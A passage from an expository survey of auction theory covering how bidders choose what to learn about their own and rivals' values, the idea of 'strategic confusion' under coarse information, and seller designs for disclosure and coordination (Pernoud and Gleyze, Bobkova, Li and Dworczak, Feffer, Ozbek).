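One reason is that an extra bidder who expects to lose will not learn its value precisely, so it adds less competition. The other is that bunched losing bids leave a large gap below the winner's value, so a reserve price can raise what the winner pays. In the three-bidder example, a reserve of 6 raises the price from 3 to 6 when exactly one bidder is in the upper half, but prevents a sale when nobody is. On balance it adds 0.75 to average revenue, compared with 0.45 if everyone knew their values. As more bidders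 join, the best reserve price approaches the highest possible value, whereas in the standard model it does not depend on the number of bidders.

Pernoud and Gleyze are less confident about this result than about their main theorems. If studying more rivals costs more, an extra bidder may discourage everyone from studying their rivals. Bidders would then learn more about their own values, which would benefit the seller.

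### Hiding who is taking part

The seller can also make studying rivals less useful. In Pernoud and Gleyze's proposal, the seller announces that it will occasionally ignore the bid of one bidder, chosen at random. A bidder who discovers a stronger rival can no longer be certain of losing, so it still has reason to learn its own value. If information is cheap enough, every bidder fully learns its own value. The seller sometimes sells to a bidder who doesn't value the item most, but by ignoring bids rarely enough, it can bring revenue as close as it likes to the standard prediction. With enough bidders, this rule raises revenue by more than the best reserve price does.

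This may be why sellers of companies make prospective buyers sign agreements not to reveal that they are taking part. A strong buyer would like its rivals to know it is bidding, because they might then skip due diligence and bid less.

The 1994 American spectrum auction may be an example of what happens when bidders do know about their rivals. The Los Angeles licence sold for $26 per resident and the Chicago one for $31, although Pernoud and Gleyze describe Los Angeles as the more profitable market. Pacific Telesis already operated in California, and its rivals knew it intended to bid. Pernoud and Gleyze suggest this may be why these rivals did not investigate the Los Angeles licence properly and bid only weakly. GTE's team thought it had little chance of winning there.

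Two prices are weak evidence, though, and the rivals had another reason for caution. If the value of a licence was partly common to all bidders, outbidding the company that knew California best would have suggested that they had overestimated its value.

The effect is stronger when bidding itself is costly. Pernoud and Gleyze show that if bidders must pay even a small fee to enter, and information is cheap, two bidders with clearly different values will almost never both enter, because the weaker one learns it would lose and stays away. In Britain's 1991 auction of television franchises, each applicant had to submit a detailed programming plan. In the Midlands and Scotland, everyone expected the existing broadcaster to win, and nobody else bid.

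Sellers cannot easily remove the incentive to study rivals by changing the auction's rules. Larson and Sandholm proved in *Strategic Deliberation and Truthful Revelation* that no auction with a few natural properties can eliminate this incentive.

### When bidders learn only about themselves

*Information Choice in Auctions* (Bobkova, 2021) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It finds that in a second-price auction, each of two bidders learns only about the features of the object that matter to that bidder alone.

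Each bidder's value in this model is the sum of a common component, such as the amount of oil in a field, and a private one, such as how well the field suits the bidder's drilling equipment. A bidder can learn about one component but not both. Learning is free, rivals cannot see which component a bidder has chosen, and the two components are equally informative about the total value.

For example, suppose each component is equally likely to be 0 or 100, and a bidder can learn one of them exactly. If both bidders learn the common component, they always make the same bid, either 50 or 150. The winner pays the object's expected value, so neither bidder gains anything on average.

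Now suppose one of them learns its private component instead, and bids 50 if it is 0 and 150 if it is 100. It still wins half the time, and the object is still worth 100 on average when it wins, because winning more often when its private component is high offsets winning less often when the common component is high. But the bids no longer move together, so the losing bid is often much lower than the winning one. The average price falls from 100 to 75, and the bidder gains 12.5 per auction.

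For the same reason, there is no equilibrium in which both bidders sometimes learn about the common component. If both learn only about their private components, neither gains by switching, because the two components are equally informative and the rival's bid is independent of both. The outcome is also efficient, since only the private components determine who should get the object.

Bobkova also lets a bidder use its one inquiry to learn the rival's private component. In a second-price auction, there is still an equilibrium in which both bidders learn only about themselves. Learning the rival's private component would not help a bidder estimate the object's value to itself, so it would have to bid the same amount whatever it found.

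Bobkova's result differs from Pernoud and Gleyze's because of how bidders pay for information. Pernoud and Gleyze's bidders can study a rival first and then decide how much to spend on learning their own values. Bobkova's bidders make a single free inquiry, so they have no later spending to save. Bobkova attributes the difference to the saving available to Pernoud and Gleyze's bidders, not to any advantage that knowing about a rival gives in a second-price auction.

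The assumption that bidders cannot see each other's choices also matters. In *Signal Structure and Strategic Information Acquisition* (Brinkman, Wellman and Page, 2014), each bidder sees which kind of information the other has chosen, but not what it revealed. In one example, two energy companies bid for a site whose value is the same to both, and each has time to assess either the oil or the gas. They would learn more between them by assessing different resources. But if the site is valuable only when it has both, and the assessments are imperfect, then in any equilibrium where they investigate at all, both assess the same resource, which lets them keep more of the profit.

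In a first-price auction, learning about a rival is valuable even when it reveals nothing about one's own value. Suppose the common component and both private components are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and each bidder can learn one of them exactly. If both bidders learn their own private components and bid as standard theory recommends, each gains 1/6 on average. But Bobkova shows that a bidder could instead learn the rival's private component, work out the rival's bid and offer slightly more. This bidder would always win, paying about 3/4 on average for an item worth 1 on average, a gain of about 1/4. This auction therefore has no equilibrium in which both bidders learn only about themselves.

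## What strategic confusion is and how coarse learning produces it

Unlike Bobkova's bidder, bidders in a first-price auction can seldom work out a rival's bid exactly. They usually know something about their rivals and must guess the rest. Several guesses may be equally reasonable, and each may lead to a different bid.

### A bidder who knows only an average

Suppose two bidders compete in a first-price auction. Their private values are drawn independently from the same distribution on [0, 1]. One bidder knows that the object is worth 0.5 to them.

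If both bidders knew the type distribution, each would bid the average of the rival's value, counting only the cases in which it is below their own:

b(v) = E[x | x ≤ v],

where v is the bidder's value and x is the rival's. This is also what the winner of a second-price auction would pay on average. When all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely, a rival's value that is below 0.5 averages 0.25, so the bidder bids 0.25.

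Now suppose the bidder does not know the type distribution, and has learned from market research only that rivals' values average 0.5. An even spread of values fits this finding, but so does the density 6x(1 − x), under which values cluster around the middle of the range. A rival's value is then still below 0.5 half the time, but the equilibrium bid is

∫₀^0.5 x · 6x(1 − x) dx ÷ 0.5 = 0.15625 ÷ 0.5 = 0.3125.

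The density 12(x − 0.5)², which clusters values at the two ends, also fits and gives a bid of 0.125. Distributions that push values still closer to the middle or the ends can produce any bid between 0 and 0.5.

The bidder has learned nothing that favours one of these distributions over another. Discovering that half of all rivals have values below 0.5 would not help either, because that is true of all three. *Strategically Analogous Mechanisms* (Feffer and Tokarski, 2026) points out that the rules of a first-price auction treat a given bid the same way whatever the type distribution, but the equilibrium bid generally varies with the distribution.

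The table shows what a bidder with a value of 0.5 gains on average from each of four bids, assuming the rival knows the true distribution and bids the equilibrium amount for it.

| Bid | Gain if values are evenly spread | Gain if values cluster in the middle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.085 |
| 0.3125 | 0.117 | 0.094 |
| 0.34 | 0.109 | 0.092 |
| 0.40 | 0.080 | 0.074 |

The bidder can see that 0.34 and 0.40 are worse than 0.3125 in both columns, but has no way to choose between 0.25 and 0.3125. A bidder who chooses wrongly between those two loses a modest 6 to 9 per cent of the best possible gain.

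### How Li and Dworczak define it

*Are Simple Mechanisms Optimal when Agents are Unsophisticated?* (Li and Dworczak, 2024) gives a general definition of this predicament, which an earlier draft (Li and Dworczak, 2020) had already called "strategic confusion". The definition starts from a ranking of each person's strategies. One strategy ranks above another if the person can recognise that it is better, and some pairs may be unranked. A strategy is undominated if no other strategy ranks above it. A person is strategically confused if they have at least two undominated strategies that they do not regard as equivalent. Li and Dworczak call a set of rules complex if it can leave someone strategically confused, and simple otherwise.

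In the example, suppose the bidder ranks one bid above another only when it earns more under every belief consistent with what the bidder has learned. No bid ranks above 0.25, because it is the best bid if values are evenly spread. No bid ranks above 0.3125 either, because it is the best bid if values cluster in the middle. The two bids are not equivalent, so the bidder is confused.

Whether people are confused therefore depends on both the rules and how well they can reason. Li and Dworczak consider a platform that arranges a trade between A and B and charges the buyer a fee of 1/3. The platform first offers A the chance to sell an asset at a price of 0. If A refuses, it offers B the chance to sell at 1/3, and if B also refuses, it offers A the chance to sell at 2/3. Suppose the asset is worth 0 to A. Selling at once gives A 0. If A refuses and B does too, A can sell and gain 2/3. But if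 A refuses and B agrees to sell, A has to buy the asset for 2/3, including the fee, and loses that amount.

A is confused if A can compare only the best and worst outcomes of each plan. If A also knows the probabilities in the example, A can work out that B will agree to sell four times in five, so refusing loses 0.4 on average. The platform doesn't need to know which kind of person A is, because a trade takes place and it collects 1/3 either way. The best rules that confuse nobody would earn it only 1/5 on average. Li and Dworczak conclude that a designer who cannot predict what confused people will do may still do better by confusing some of them.

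### How Feffer applies it to coarse learning

In Feffer (2024), *Scoring Auctions with Coarse Beliefs*, bidders reason correctly, and their confusion comes from the limits of what they have learned. Two firms compete for a public contract by offering a price and a quality. Each firm knows its own costs but not the type distribution from which the other's costs are drawn. Large contracts come up too rarely for firms to learn that distribution from experience, so they do research before bidding.

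Feffer represents this research as learning moments, which are averages of some function of a rival's type. The average cost is one moment, and the probability that a rival's cost is below $5 million is another. A firm may privately choose any finite number of moments and learn each exactly. It cannot learn the full distribution, however much it spends, because no finite list of averages determines a distribution when any distribution is possible. Many distributions remain consistent with what the firm has learned, and they generally call for different bids. Feffer writes that the firms have "no rational method" of choosing between such beliefs, and calls the result strategic confusion.

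Coarse learning leaves a bidder strategically confused only if the facts the bidder has missed would change the best bid. In an ordinary first-price auction, two well-chosen moments are enough to determine the best bid, but one never is.

### Related conditions that are not confusion

A bidder who knows that an object is equally likely to be worth 60 or 140 faces risk, which is uncertainty with known odds, and can average the two values. The market researcher in the first-price example can't average over the possible type distributions, because the research didn't show how likely each one is.

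Bidders who randomise in equilibrium are not confused either. In the mixed equilibrium of Thompson and Leyton-Brown's 0-or-1 game, each bidder knows how likely the rival is to learn. At that probability, learning and not learning are equally profitable, so neither choice is a mistake. A bidder who did not know the probability could not tell which choice was better.

Strategic confusion is also different from not knowing one's own value. The bidder in the first-price example knows the object is worth exactly 0.5 and is still confused about what to bid. A bidder in a second-price auction may not know the object's value, but she is not confused, because her best bid is her estimate of it. This is true even if she has no idea what her rivals have learned or will bid, a condition called strategic uncertainty.

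### What the rival has learned

So far the first-price bidder has had to guess only the type distribution, because we assumed the rival knew it. If the rival has done equally rough research, the bidder must also guess what the rival believes, since the rival's bid depends on those beliefs.

Suppose the bidder's value is still 0.5, and the rival bids as in the equilibrium where everyone believes the same one of the two distributions is correct. The bidder's best bid then depends on both the true distribution and the rival's belief.

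| True distribution | Rival believes values are evenly spread | Rival believes values cluster in the middle |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Clustered in the middle | 0.29 | 0.31 |

Even a bidder who discovered the true distribution would not have a settled bid. The table also doesn't show the whole difficulty, because a rival who is unsure what this bidder has learned will take that uncertainty into account when bidding.

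Gretschko and Mass (2023), in *Worst-Case Equilibria in First-Price Auctions*, study bidders who know only the average of their rivals' values, and they separate the same two kinds of uncertainty. They note that a bidder can use Nash equilibrium to work out what strategies to expect when there is a single distribution, but not when many distributions are possible.

Feffer's bidders never see what their rivals have learned, and they do not start from shared probabilities, only from a common knowledge of the kinds of information anyone could acquire. Feffer makes the problem manageable by looking for equilibria, in which each bidder correctly anticipates how a rival of any given type would learn and bid. A belief about the distribution of types then implies a belief about what the rival has learned, and all further beliefs about beliefs. Bidders no longer need to form those beliefs separately,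 but this leaves open which type distribution they believe.

### When bidders learn their own values coarsely

Feffer's bidders already know their own types and learn coarsely about the distribution of their rivals' types. Feffer does not extend the term "strategic confusion" to bidders who learn coarsely about their own values, and whether that extension is justified depends on the auction.

In a second-price auction with private values, where bidders can investigate only themselves, each bidder should bid their estimate, but what they should learn depends on what their rival learns. In the game where each bidder asks one question, the best cut is 2/3 if the rival's is 1/3, and 1/3 if the rival's is 2/3. A bidder who guesses the rival's cut wrong earns 0.111 instead of 0.148.

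The term "strategic confusion" fits this situation, but the confusion has a different source. These bidders know the type distribution and lack only a way to predict each other's questions. Equilibrium reasoning does not give them one, because the game has several equilibria.

Gleyze and Pernoud (2023) show in *Informationally Simple Incentives* that a dominant strategy at the bidding stage does not guarantee one for the whole game, including the learning stage. Participants can have a dominant strategy for the whole game only if they have no incentive to learn about one another's preferences.

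In a first-price auction, the best bid is also uncertain. Suppose two bidders' values are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and one bidder has learned little and estimates their value at 0.5. The rival expects this bidder to know their value exactly, and so bids half of their own estimate.

| What the rival has learned about the rival's own value | Rival's bid | Best bid with an estimate of 0.5 | Average gain |
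|---|---|---|---|
| Its exact amount | Anywhere from 0 to 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Whether it is above 0.5 | 0.125 or 0.375 | Just above 0.125 | 0.188 |
| Nothing | 0.25 | Just above 0.25 | 0.25 |

Mistakes can cost much more here than in the earlier example. A bid just above 0.125 earns nothing if the rival has learned nothing, and a bid just above 0.25 gives up a third of the possible gain if the rival has learned whether their own value is above 0.5.

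The rival's learning also affects how much this bidder should learn. Knowing their own value exactly is worth 0.042 to the bidder if the rival has learned theirs exactly, but 0.031 if the rival has learned nothing. If exact learning costs 0.035, the bidder should pay for it in the first case but not in the second.

The rival's estimate averages 0.5 in every row of the table, because learning spreads estimates out without moving their average. So a bidder can know the distribution of values and still know only the average of the estimates on which rivals base their bids. Gretschko and Mass give this as one reason to study bidders who know only an average, since bidders may be learning their own values without knowing how their rivals learn theirs. Some forms of partial learning would turn evenly spread values into estimates with the density 6x(1 − x), and the bidder would again face the choice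 between 0.25 and 0.3125. Partial learning could not produce the density 12(x − 0.5)² from those values, because estimates are never more spread out than the values behind them.

The next table compares the two stages for bidders with private values who share a common prior.

| Auction | What bidders can investigate | Is the best thing to learn clear? | Is the best bid clear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | Their own values | No | Yes |
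| Second-price | Their own and their rivals' values | No | Only under further assumptions |
| First-price | Their own values | No | No |

The further assumptions in the second row are ones like those that Pernoud and Gleyze make.

### Can a rational bidder be confused?

Many decision theorists would say that a rational bidder can never be in this position. In the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, a rational person attaches a probability to everything that might be true, including each type distribution and each thing a rival might have learned. The bidder with a value of 0.5 would then average over the possibilities. If the rival knows the true distribution, and the bidder thinks even and clustered values are equally likely, the best bid is about 0.28. It falls to about 0.26 if the bidder's odds are nine to one in favour of even values, and rises to about 0.31 if they are nine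 to one in favour of clustered values. Li and Dworczak accept, in their own terms, that a fully rational bidder with such probabilities could rank every strategy, so no rules would be complex.

Feffer replies that having a prior does not solve the problem. Firms in the model are Bayesian, so each starts with a prior over type distributions, updates it correctly after doing research, and maximises its expected profit. But the prior is arbitrary, because the firm forms it without any information. Two firms with the same costs and the same research could bid differently, and neither could show that the other had made a mistake. In this sense, a bidder is confused when its best bid depends on a choice of prior that nothing it knows can justify.

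The objection is also weaker for a bidder in an auction than for a person deciding alone. A bidder's own prior does not reveal the rival's, and the best bid depends on both. Theorists usually fill this gap by assuming a common prior, which is demanding. *An Equilibrium Model of the First-Price Auction with Strategic Uncertainty* (2022) describes a prior as an infinite sequence of beliefs about moments that must all be consistent with how people bid in a Bayes–Nash equilibrium. Compte and Postlewaite (2013), in *Simple Auctions*, add that bidders who know the prior can draw precise conclusions about their rivals' information from their own, and question whether real bidders know enough to do so.

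Other theorists deny that rationality requires a single prior. Echenique, Miyashita and colleagues (2022), in *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning*, discuss a rule due to Truman Bewley, under which a person has a set of possible probabilities and switches from one option to another only if the second is better under all of them. In the table of four bids, Bewley's rule ranks 0.3125 above both 0.34 and 0.40, but does not rank 0.25 against 0.3125.

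Echenique and colleagues propose a more cautious rule for people who find it hard to compare options case by case. Under this rule, they choose one option over another only if its worst average result beats the other's best. They would still reject a bid of 0.40 in favour of 0.3125, because 0.3125 earns at least 0.094 on average and 0.40 earns at most 0.080. But they could not reject 0.34, because it might earn 0.109. People who are less able to compare options case by case are left with more bids to choose from.

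Li and Dworczak offer another answer, which doesn't require any bidder to feel unsure. The ranking of strategies can represent what the auction's designer is willing to assume about the bidders. Each bidder may have settled on a prior and know exactly what to bid, but a seller who doesn't know those priors cannot predict the bids. In the example with a known average, the seller could predict only that a bidder with a value of 0.5 will bid below 0.5.

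## Resolving the confusion with an equilibrium, a decision rule or a coordinator

The first-price bidder with a value of 0.5 cannot tell from research alone whether to bid 0.25 or 0.3125. Economists can settle this choice in several ways, each of which adds something to what the bidder has learned.

### A common prior and an equilibrium

The standard method treats learning and bidding as one game and looks for its Bayes–Nash equilibrium. A strategy specifies what a bidder will investigate and what they will bid after each possible finding. Bidders don't see what their rivals have learned, but in equilibrium they can work out what their rivals chose to investigate.

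Suppose two bidders in a first-price auction have values equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and each can pay 0.035 to learn their value exactly or learn nothing. In one equilibrium, both pay and then bid half their value, because learning is worth 0.042 against a rival who does the same. A bidder who expects this equilibrium need not worry that the rival has learned nothing, because a rival who also expects this equilibrium would do worse by staying uninformed.

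This reasoning needs a common prior. In the mean-only example, a common prior determines one bid between 0 and 0.5, but the market research gives no reason to prefer that prior to another.

Even with a common prior, a game may have several equilibria, as the 0-or-1 and one-question games do. A bidder who knows all of them still does not know which one the rival has in mind.

### A shared signal

A coin flip that both bidders can see would resolve the confusion. In the 0-or-1 game, heads could mean that A learns and B does not, and tails the reverse. With a learning cost of 0.1, the bidder assigned to learn gets 0.15 by learning and 0 by refusing. The other gets 0.25 by staying uninformed and 0.15 by learning, so both do better by following the coin.

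This is a simple case of correlated equilibrium, a concept introduced by Robert Aumann. A mediator draws a combination of actions from a known distribution and tells each player only their own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if every player does best by following their instruction when the others follow theirs.

A mediator who gives private instructions can achieve outcomes that a public coin cannot. Suppose the mediator draws one of eight cards. For three of the cards, the mediator tells A to learn and B not to. For another three, the instructions are reversed, and for the other two, the mediator tells both bidders not to learn. A bidder told to learn knows that the rival will not, and so prefers learning. A bidder told not to learn believes that the rival is learning with probability 3/5. Staying uninformed then earns 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15, the same as learning, so the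 bidder is willing to obey.

| How the bidders coordinate | Each bidder's average payoff | Seller's revenue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each randomises separately | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Public coin | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| Eight cards | 0.15 | 0.3125 | 0.6125 |

The seller would not want to provide the coin but would gain from providing the cards. No other set of instructions that both bidders would follow gives the seller more in this game.

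In the one-question game, bidders who separately choose 1/3 or 2/3 at random pick the same cut half the time and earn 0.130 each on average. If they use a shared coin to assign them different cuts, they earn 0.148 each.

The signal works only if the bidders expect each other to use it. If each thinks the other will ignore it, they face the same game as they would without it. They also learn only who will do what from such a signal, so two bidders who disagree about the type distribution will still disagree after the coin toss.

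### Filling the gaps with maximum entropy

A bidder can also adopt a rule for choosing among admissible beliefs, such as selecting the distribution with the most entropy, which is roughly the one that assumes the least beyond the known facts. Giordano (2026), in *Coordination Mechanisms with Partially Specified Probabilities*, studies players who do this when a mediator reveals only some averages of the process that generates its messages. Players who know how often each message occurs, but not how the messages are related, treat them as independent. Players who know only which combinations of messages are possible treat those combinations as equally likely.

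The uniform distribution has the most entropy of all distributions on the range from 0 to 1, and its mean is 0.5. Under the rule, the mean-only bidder therefore assumes that values are uniformly distributed and, if the rival does the same, bids 0.25.

The answer depends on how the bidder describes the unknown quantity, even when the research findings are the same. Suppose the bidder thinks in terms of the square root of a rival's value, as a buyer of square plots might think of their sides rather than their areas. The maximum-entropy distribution of that square root, given that the value itself averages 0.5, leads to a bid of about 0.21. Giordano notes a similar feature of the rule, that splitting one message into two with the same meaning changes what players believe.

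A mediator can exploit this. In the 0-or-1 game, suppose the mediator has three possible messages for each bidder: "don't learn", "learn" on a blue card and "learn" on a green card. The mediator truthfully announces that either both bidders will get "don't learn", or one will get "don't learn" and the other will get a blue or a green card. In fact, the mediator always sends "don't learn" to both.

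Bidders who follow the maximum-entropy rule give each of the five combinations a probability of 1/5. A bidder who receives "don't learn" is then in one of three equally likely situations, and the rival is learning in two of them. Staying uninformed seems to be worth 0.25 × 2/3 = 0.167, more than the 0.15 from learning. Both bidders therefore stay uninformed and bid 0.5, so the seller collects 0.5 and they earn nothing. The second colour is necessary because with a single "learn" message there would be three combinations, staying uninformed would seem to be worth only 0.125, and both bidders would disobey.

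Giordano proves that a mediator can bring about, at least approximately, any outcome made up of combinations of actions that could occur in some correlated equilibrium. The result holds for entropy and for any other rule in a broad class that treats all combinations alike and never rules out something the evidence allows.

### Preparing for the worst

A cautious bidder might judge each bid by its lowest average payoff under any admissible distribution, and choose the bid for which that figure is highest. Suppose the rival bids half of their value. A bid of b then beats rivals with values up to 2b. Given a mean of 0.5, the least favourable distribution puts every rival either at 0 or just above 2b, and the bid wins with probability 1 − 0.25/b. The guaranteed payoff for a bidder with a value of 0.5 is therefore

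(0.5 − b)(1 − 0.25/b),

which is largest at a bid of about 0.354, where it equals 0.043. The guarantee has a price. If values are in fact evenly spread, this bid earns 0.104 on average, 17 per cent less than a bid of 0.25.

If the rival also follows the rule, the rule no longer determines a bid for someone whose value is exactly 0.5. A bidder with a value t above 0.5 is guaranteed only a 1 − 0.5/t probability of winning, and in equilibrium bids 0.5 × ln(2t)/(1 − 0.5/t) for any t below 1. This bid is about 0.55 when t is 0.6, and only slightly above 0.5 when t is just above 0.5. For the bidder with a value of exactly 0.5, the least favourable distribution gives almost every rival a value just above 0.5, and these rivals bid more than 0.5. Every bid up to 0.5 therefore guarantees a payoff of zero, so the rule cannot choose among these bids.

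Gretschko and Mass, in *Endogenous Worst-Case Beliefs in First-Price Auctions*, reverse the order. Their bidder first picks the distribution that minimizes the best achievable payoff, then bids optimally against it. They say bidders they have advised in large auctions typically draw up several scenarios about their competitors and prepare for the worst one.

In their simplest example, values can be 0, an intermediate amount or 1, and bidders know only the mean. The equilibrium below is for two bidders, an intermediate value of 0.5 and a mean of 0.4.

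| Own value | Believed chance that the rival's value is 0 | 0.5 | 1 | Bid | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 80% | 0% | Random, from 0 to 0.4 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 45% | 30% | 25% | Random, from 0.4 to 0.55 | 0.45 |

The bidder with a value of 0.5 believes that nobody has a value of 1. This is the worst case for that bidder, even though it rules out the strongest rivals. In equilibrium, the bidder is sure to beat only rivals with a value of 0, and with a fixed mean, these are rarest when nobody has a value of 1. As the mean rises towards 0.5, the bidder's bids bunch just below 0.5 and the expected payoff falls to zero.

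The bidder with the highest value always wins in this equilibrium, as in a second-price auction. But the two rows of the table describe different populations of rivals. This difference comes entirely from the rule, because both bidders have the same evidence and each one's value gives no information about the other's. Gretschko and Mass also find that whether a first-price or a second-price auction earns more can depend on the true distribution, although for some means and intermediate values one format earns more whatever that distribution is.

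### Eliminating bids that no belief supports

A bidder who will not go beyond the evidence can only discard bids that are optimal under no admissible belief, assume that rivals do the same, and repeat. In the mean-only example, this rules out only bids of 0.5 or more. Every bid between 0 and 0.5 is the equilibrium bid for some distribution with the right mean, and an equilibrium bid survives any number of rounds.

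| Method | Bid at a value of 0.5 when rivals' values average 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Common prior of evenly spread values | 0.25 |
| Common prior of values clustered in the middle | 0.3125 |
| Maximum entropy over values | 0.25 |
| Maximum entropy over square roots of values | 0.21 |
| Worst case, if the rival bids half their value | 0.354 |
| Worst case, if the rival follows the same rule | Any bid up to 0.5 |
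| Elimination | Any bid between 0 and 0.5 |

Elimination becomes useful when the designer can change the payments. Ollár and Penta (2017), in *Full Implementation and Belief Restrictions*, look for payments under which only one way of behaving survives elimination. They show that payments that make honesty an equilibrium also leave it as the only surviving behavior if people's reports have a weak enough effect on one another's best reports.

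Suppose two firms each report a private cost, and the payments make it best for each to overstate its cost by twice the amount it expects the other to understate, and vice versa. If A expects B to understate by 1, A overstates by 2. If B expects that, B understates by 4, and so on, so elimination never narrows the reports to one. If the factor were one half, each round would halve the possible errors, and only honest reports would remain.

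Information about averages can reduce the factor. If everyone knows that costs average 10, the designer can add a payment equal to a multiple of a firm's own report times the gap between the other firm's report and 10. With the right multiple, this payment cancels the effect of any misreporting the firm expects, so its best report depends only on the other firm's average cost, which it already knows. Ollár and Penta's method requires only moments of this kind, not the whole type distribution. But it replaces the rules of the game, so it does not help someone bidding in an ordinary first-price auction.

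### A seller who charges for learning

The seller of a company already controls the data room and the meetings with management, and could use them to decide who learns what. Ozbek's 2025 design has two stages. Each bidder first reports their starting estimate and their cost of learning, pays a fee, and registers the research they will do. They then do the research and bid in a second-price auction with no reserve price.

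The second-price rule gives bidders the right incentive to learn, so the seller lets them choose their research freely and earns extra money only through the fee. The fee cannot depend on the reported cost of learning, because every bidder would report whichever cost carried the lowest fee. It can depend on the starting estimate, because the seller sees the registered research and can check that the estimate is consistent with it. Within these limits, the seller charges as much as the bidders with the highest learning costs will pay.

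If checking is expensive, the seller can audit some bidders at random, and the larger the penalty for a false report, the fewer audits the seller needs. A seller who cannot check anything has to charge everyone the same fee.

This design does not maximise revenue in general, although Ozbek presents a theorem that it maximises welfare and revenue together. An example is the 0-or-1 game when each bidder's cost of learning is private and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.25. If both bidders choose freely, there is an equilibrium in which each learns when the cost is below 0.125. The auction then brings in 0.3125 on average, and each bidder is willing to pay a fee of 0.125 to take part, for a total of 0.563.

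If the seller lowers the fee to 0.083 and charges another 0.083 to anyone who wants to learn, bidders learn only when the cost is below 0.083, and total revenue rises to 0.583. Welfare falls from 0.625 to 0.611, but the bidders' combined profit falls by more, from 0.063 to 0.028.

Ozbek's 2026 paper contains the explanation. When learning costs are private, the seller should count a cost of r as

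r + F(r)/f(r),

where F(r) is the probability that a bidder's cost is at most r, and f(r) is the density at r. The extra term arises because allowing bidders with high costs to learn makes it more attractive for bidders with low costs to pretend that theirs are high. In the example it doubles the cost, so the seller wants less learning than would be best for everyone together.

If the choice is left to the bidders, they also don't know which equilibrium to expect. In the example without the extra charge, any two cost cutoffs that add up to 0.25 form an equilibrium, including one in which A always learns and B never does.

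### A seller who assigns learning

In the 2026 design, bidders report their starting probabilities and learning costs, and the seller then assigns each a test. The assignment may be random and may depend on everyone's reports. Bidders run their tests and report the results, and the seller decides who gets the object and who pays what. The seller may also pay bidders. Bidders commit to the whole procedure before seeing their results and cannot withdraw after bad news.

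The paper's worked example has two bidders whose values are 0 or 1. Each starts with a 1/5 or 2/5 probability of having the high value and can take a test that is right six times in seven. The test costs at most 1/245, or about 0.004.

| Design | Seller's revenue |
|---|---|
| Second-price auction with truthful bids, whatever tests the seller assigns | At most 0.350 |
| Test both, compensate them, second-price auction with a reserve of 0.6 | 0.353 |
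| Test both, with the best rules for allocation and payment | 0.388 |
| Tests also depend on reported costs | 0.388, higher by 0.0004 |

Better payments can explain only part of the gain. If the seller tests both bidders and always gives the object to the one with the higher estimate, revenue cannot exceed 0.372. Higher revenue requires a different allocation rule. If two bidders with low starting probabilities get bad news, the seller keeps the object, although each still values it at 0.04 on average. If two bidders with high starting probabilities get bad news, one of them receives it. Keeping the object in the first case deters bidders with high probabilities from claiming to have low ones.

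Tailoring the tests to costs adds about 0.1 per cent. The seller tests both bidders unless both report high probabilities and at least one reports a high cost. In that case the seller tests only one, choosing the bidder with the lower reported cost if the costs differ. The tested bidder gets the object if the news is good, and the other bidder gets it otherwise.

Ozbek proves that a best design exists when the seller has finitely many tests to choose from, and gives a method of approximating it when there are also finitely many starting probabilities. The design removes the coordination problem of the 0-or-1 game because the seller names the bidder who will learn. It still needs a common prior. The bidders' starting probabilities are private, but everyone knows the distribution from which those probabilities and the learning costs are drawn.

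### A seller who discloses, and bidders who check

Bidders can often do their own research, whatever the seller assigns. In *Optimal Information Disclosure in Classic Auctions Revisited*, the seller first commits to a disclosure policy. Each bidder receives a private signal and then secretly chooses how hard to check their value, which determines the probability of learning it exactly. The bidders then compete in a second-price auction.

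If nobody can check, the seller does best by telling bidders with low values exactly what their values are and telling the rest only that theirs are high, according to a theorem published in 2022 by Dirk Bergemann and four co-authors. The share of values that counts as low depends on the number of bidders but not on the distribution of values. With three bidders whose values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the seller reveals values below 0.25 and lumps the others together. Everyone in the high group bids 0.625, and average revenue is 0.553, compared with 0.5 if all the bidders knew their values.

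Members of the high group have a strong reason to check, because they know only that their values lie between 0.25 and 1. If the others do not check, finding out the exact value is worth 0.088 to a member, three times what that member expects to earn without checking.

The paper proves that the checking stage has exactly one equilibrium in which all bidders follow the same rule, provided that each increase in the probability of learning costs more than the one before. If bidders do follow the same rule, the seller can therefore work out how they will respond to any disclosure. The proof does not rule out equilibria in which bidders follow different rules, like those in the 0-or-1 game.

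With three bidders, evenly spread values and a checking cost proportional to the square of the probability of learning, the 2022 policy is no longer the best. The paper finds the best dividing line, then shows that splitting the high group more finely earns strictly more. It proves that a best disclosure policy exists but does not identify it.

### Predicting without choosing a belief

An outside analyst who doesn't know what bidders have learned can work out what could happen in every possible case. In *First-Price Auctions with General Information Structures* (2017), Bergemann, Brooks and Morris fix the distribution of values and allow bidders to have any information about their own and each other's values. They then find the lowest winning bids that could occur in any equilibrium.

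The bound comes from one kind of deviation, in which a bidder raises every bid below some level b to b. The bidder now wins the auctions they would have lost to a winning bid below b, and gains their value minus b in each. They also pay more in the auctions they would have won anyway with a bid below b. In equilibrium the gains cannot exceed the extra payments, so winning bids can be low only if the losers' values are low too.

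For two bidders with independent values evenly spread between 0 and 1, this condition implies an average winning bid of at least 5/3 − π/2, or about 0.096. At least one information structure has an equilibrium that reaches this bound, in which bidders are indifferent between their own bids and all higher ones. Revenue is 0.333 when both bidders know only their own values, and 0.5 when neither knows anything. Revenue can therefore differ by a factor of five or more depending on what bidders have learned.

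Brooks and Du use such minimums to choose between mechanisms. They call a mechanism's worst result over all information structures and equilibria its guarantee. The second-price auction has a poor guarantee because if one bidder always bids 1 and the other always bids 0, neither can gain by changing their bid, and the seller gets nothing.

*Private Private Information in Second-Price Auction* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studies a seller who chooses what bidders know, provided that one bidder's signal reveals nothing about another's. Each signal may still depend on everyone's values, so bidding one's own estimate is no longer a dominant strategy.

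They show that the seller can still arrange the signals so that the bidder who values the object most wins it and the seller takes the entire surplus. Bidders bid their signals, and the winner's expected value after winning equals the second-highest signal, which is the price. This equilibrium leaves some bidders indifferent between several bids, but a small adjustment gives each a single best bid and costs the seller almost nothing.

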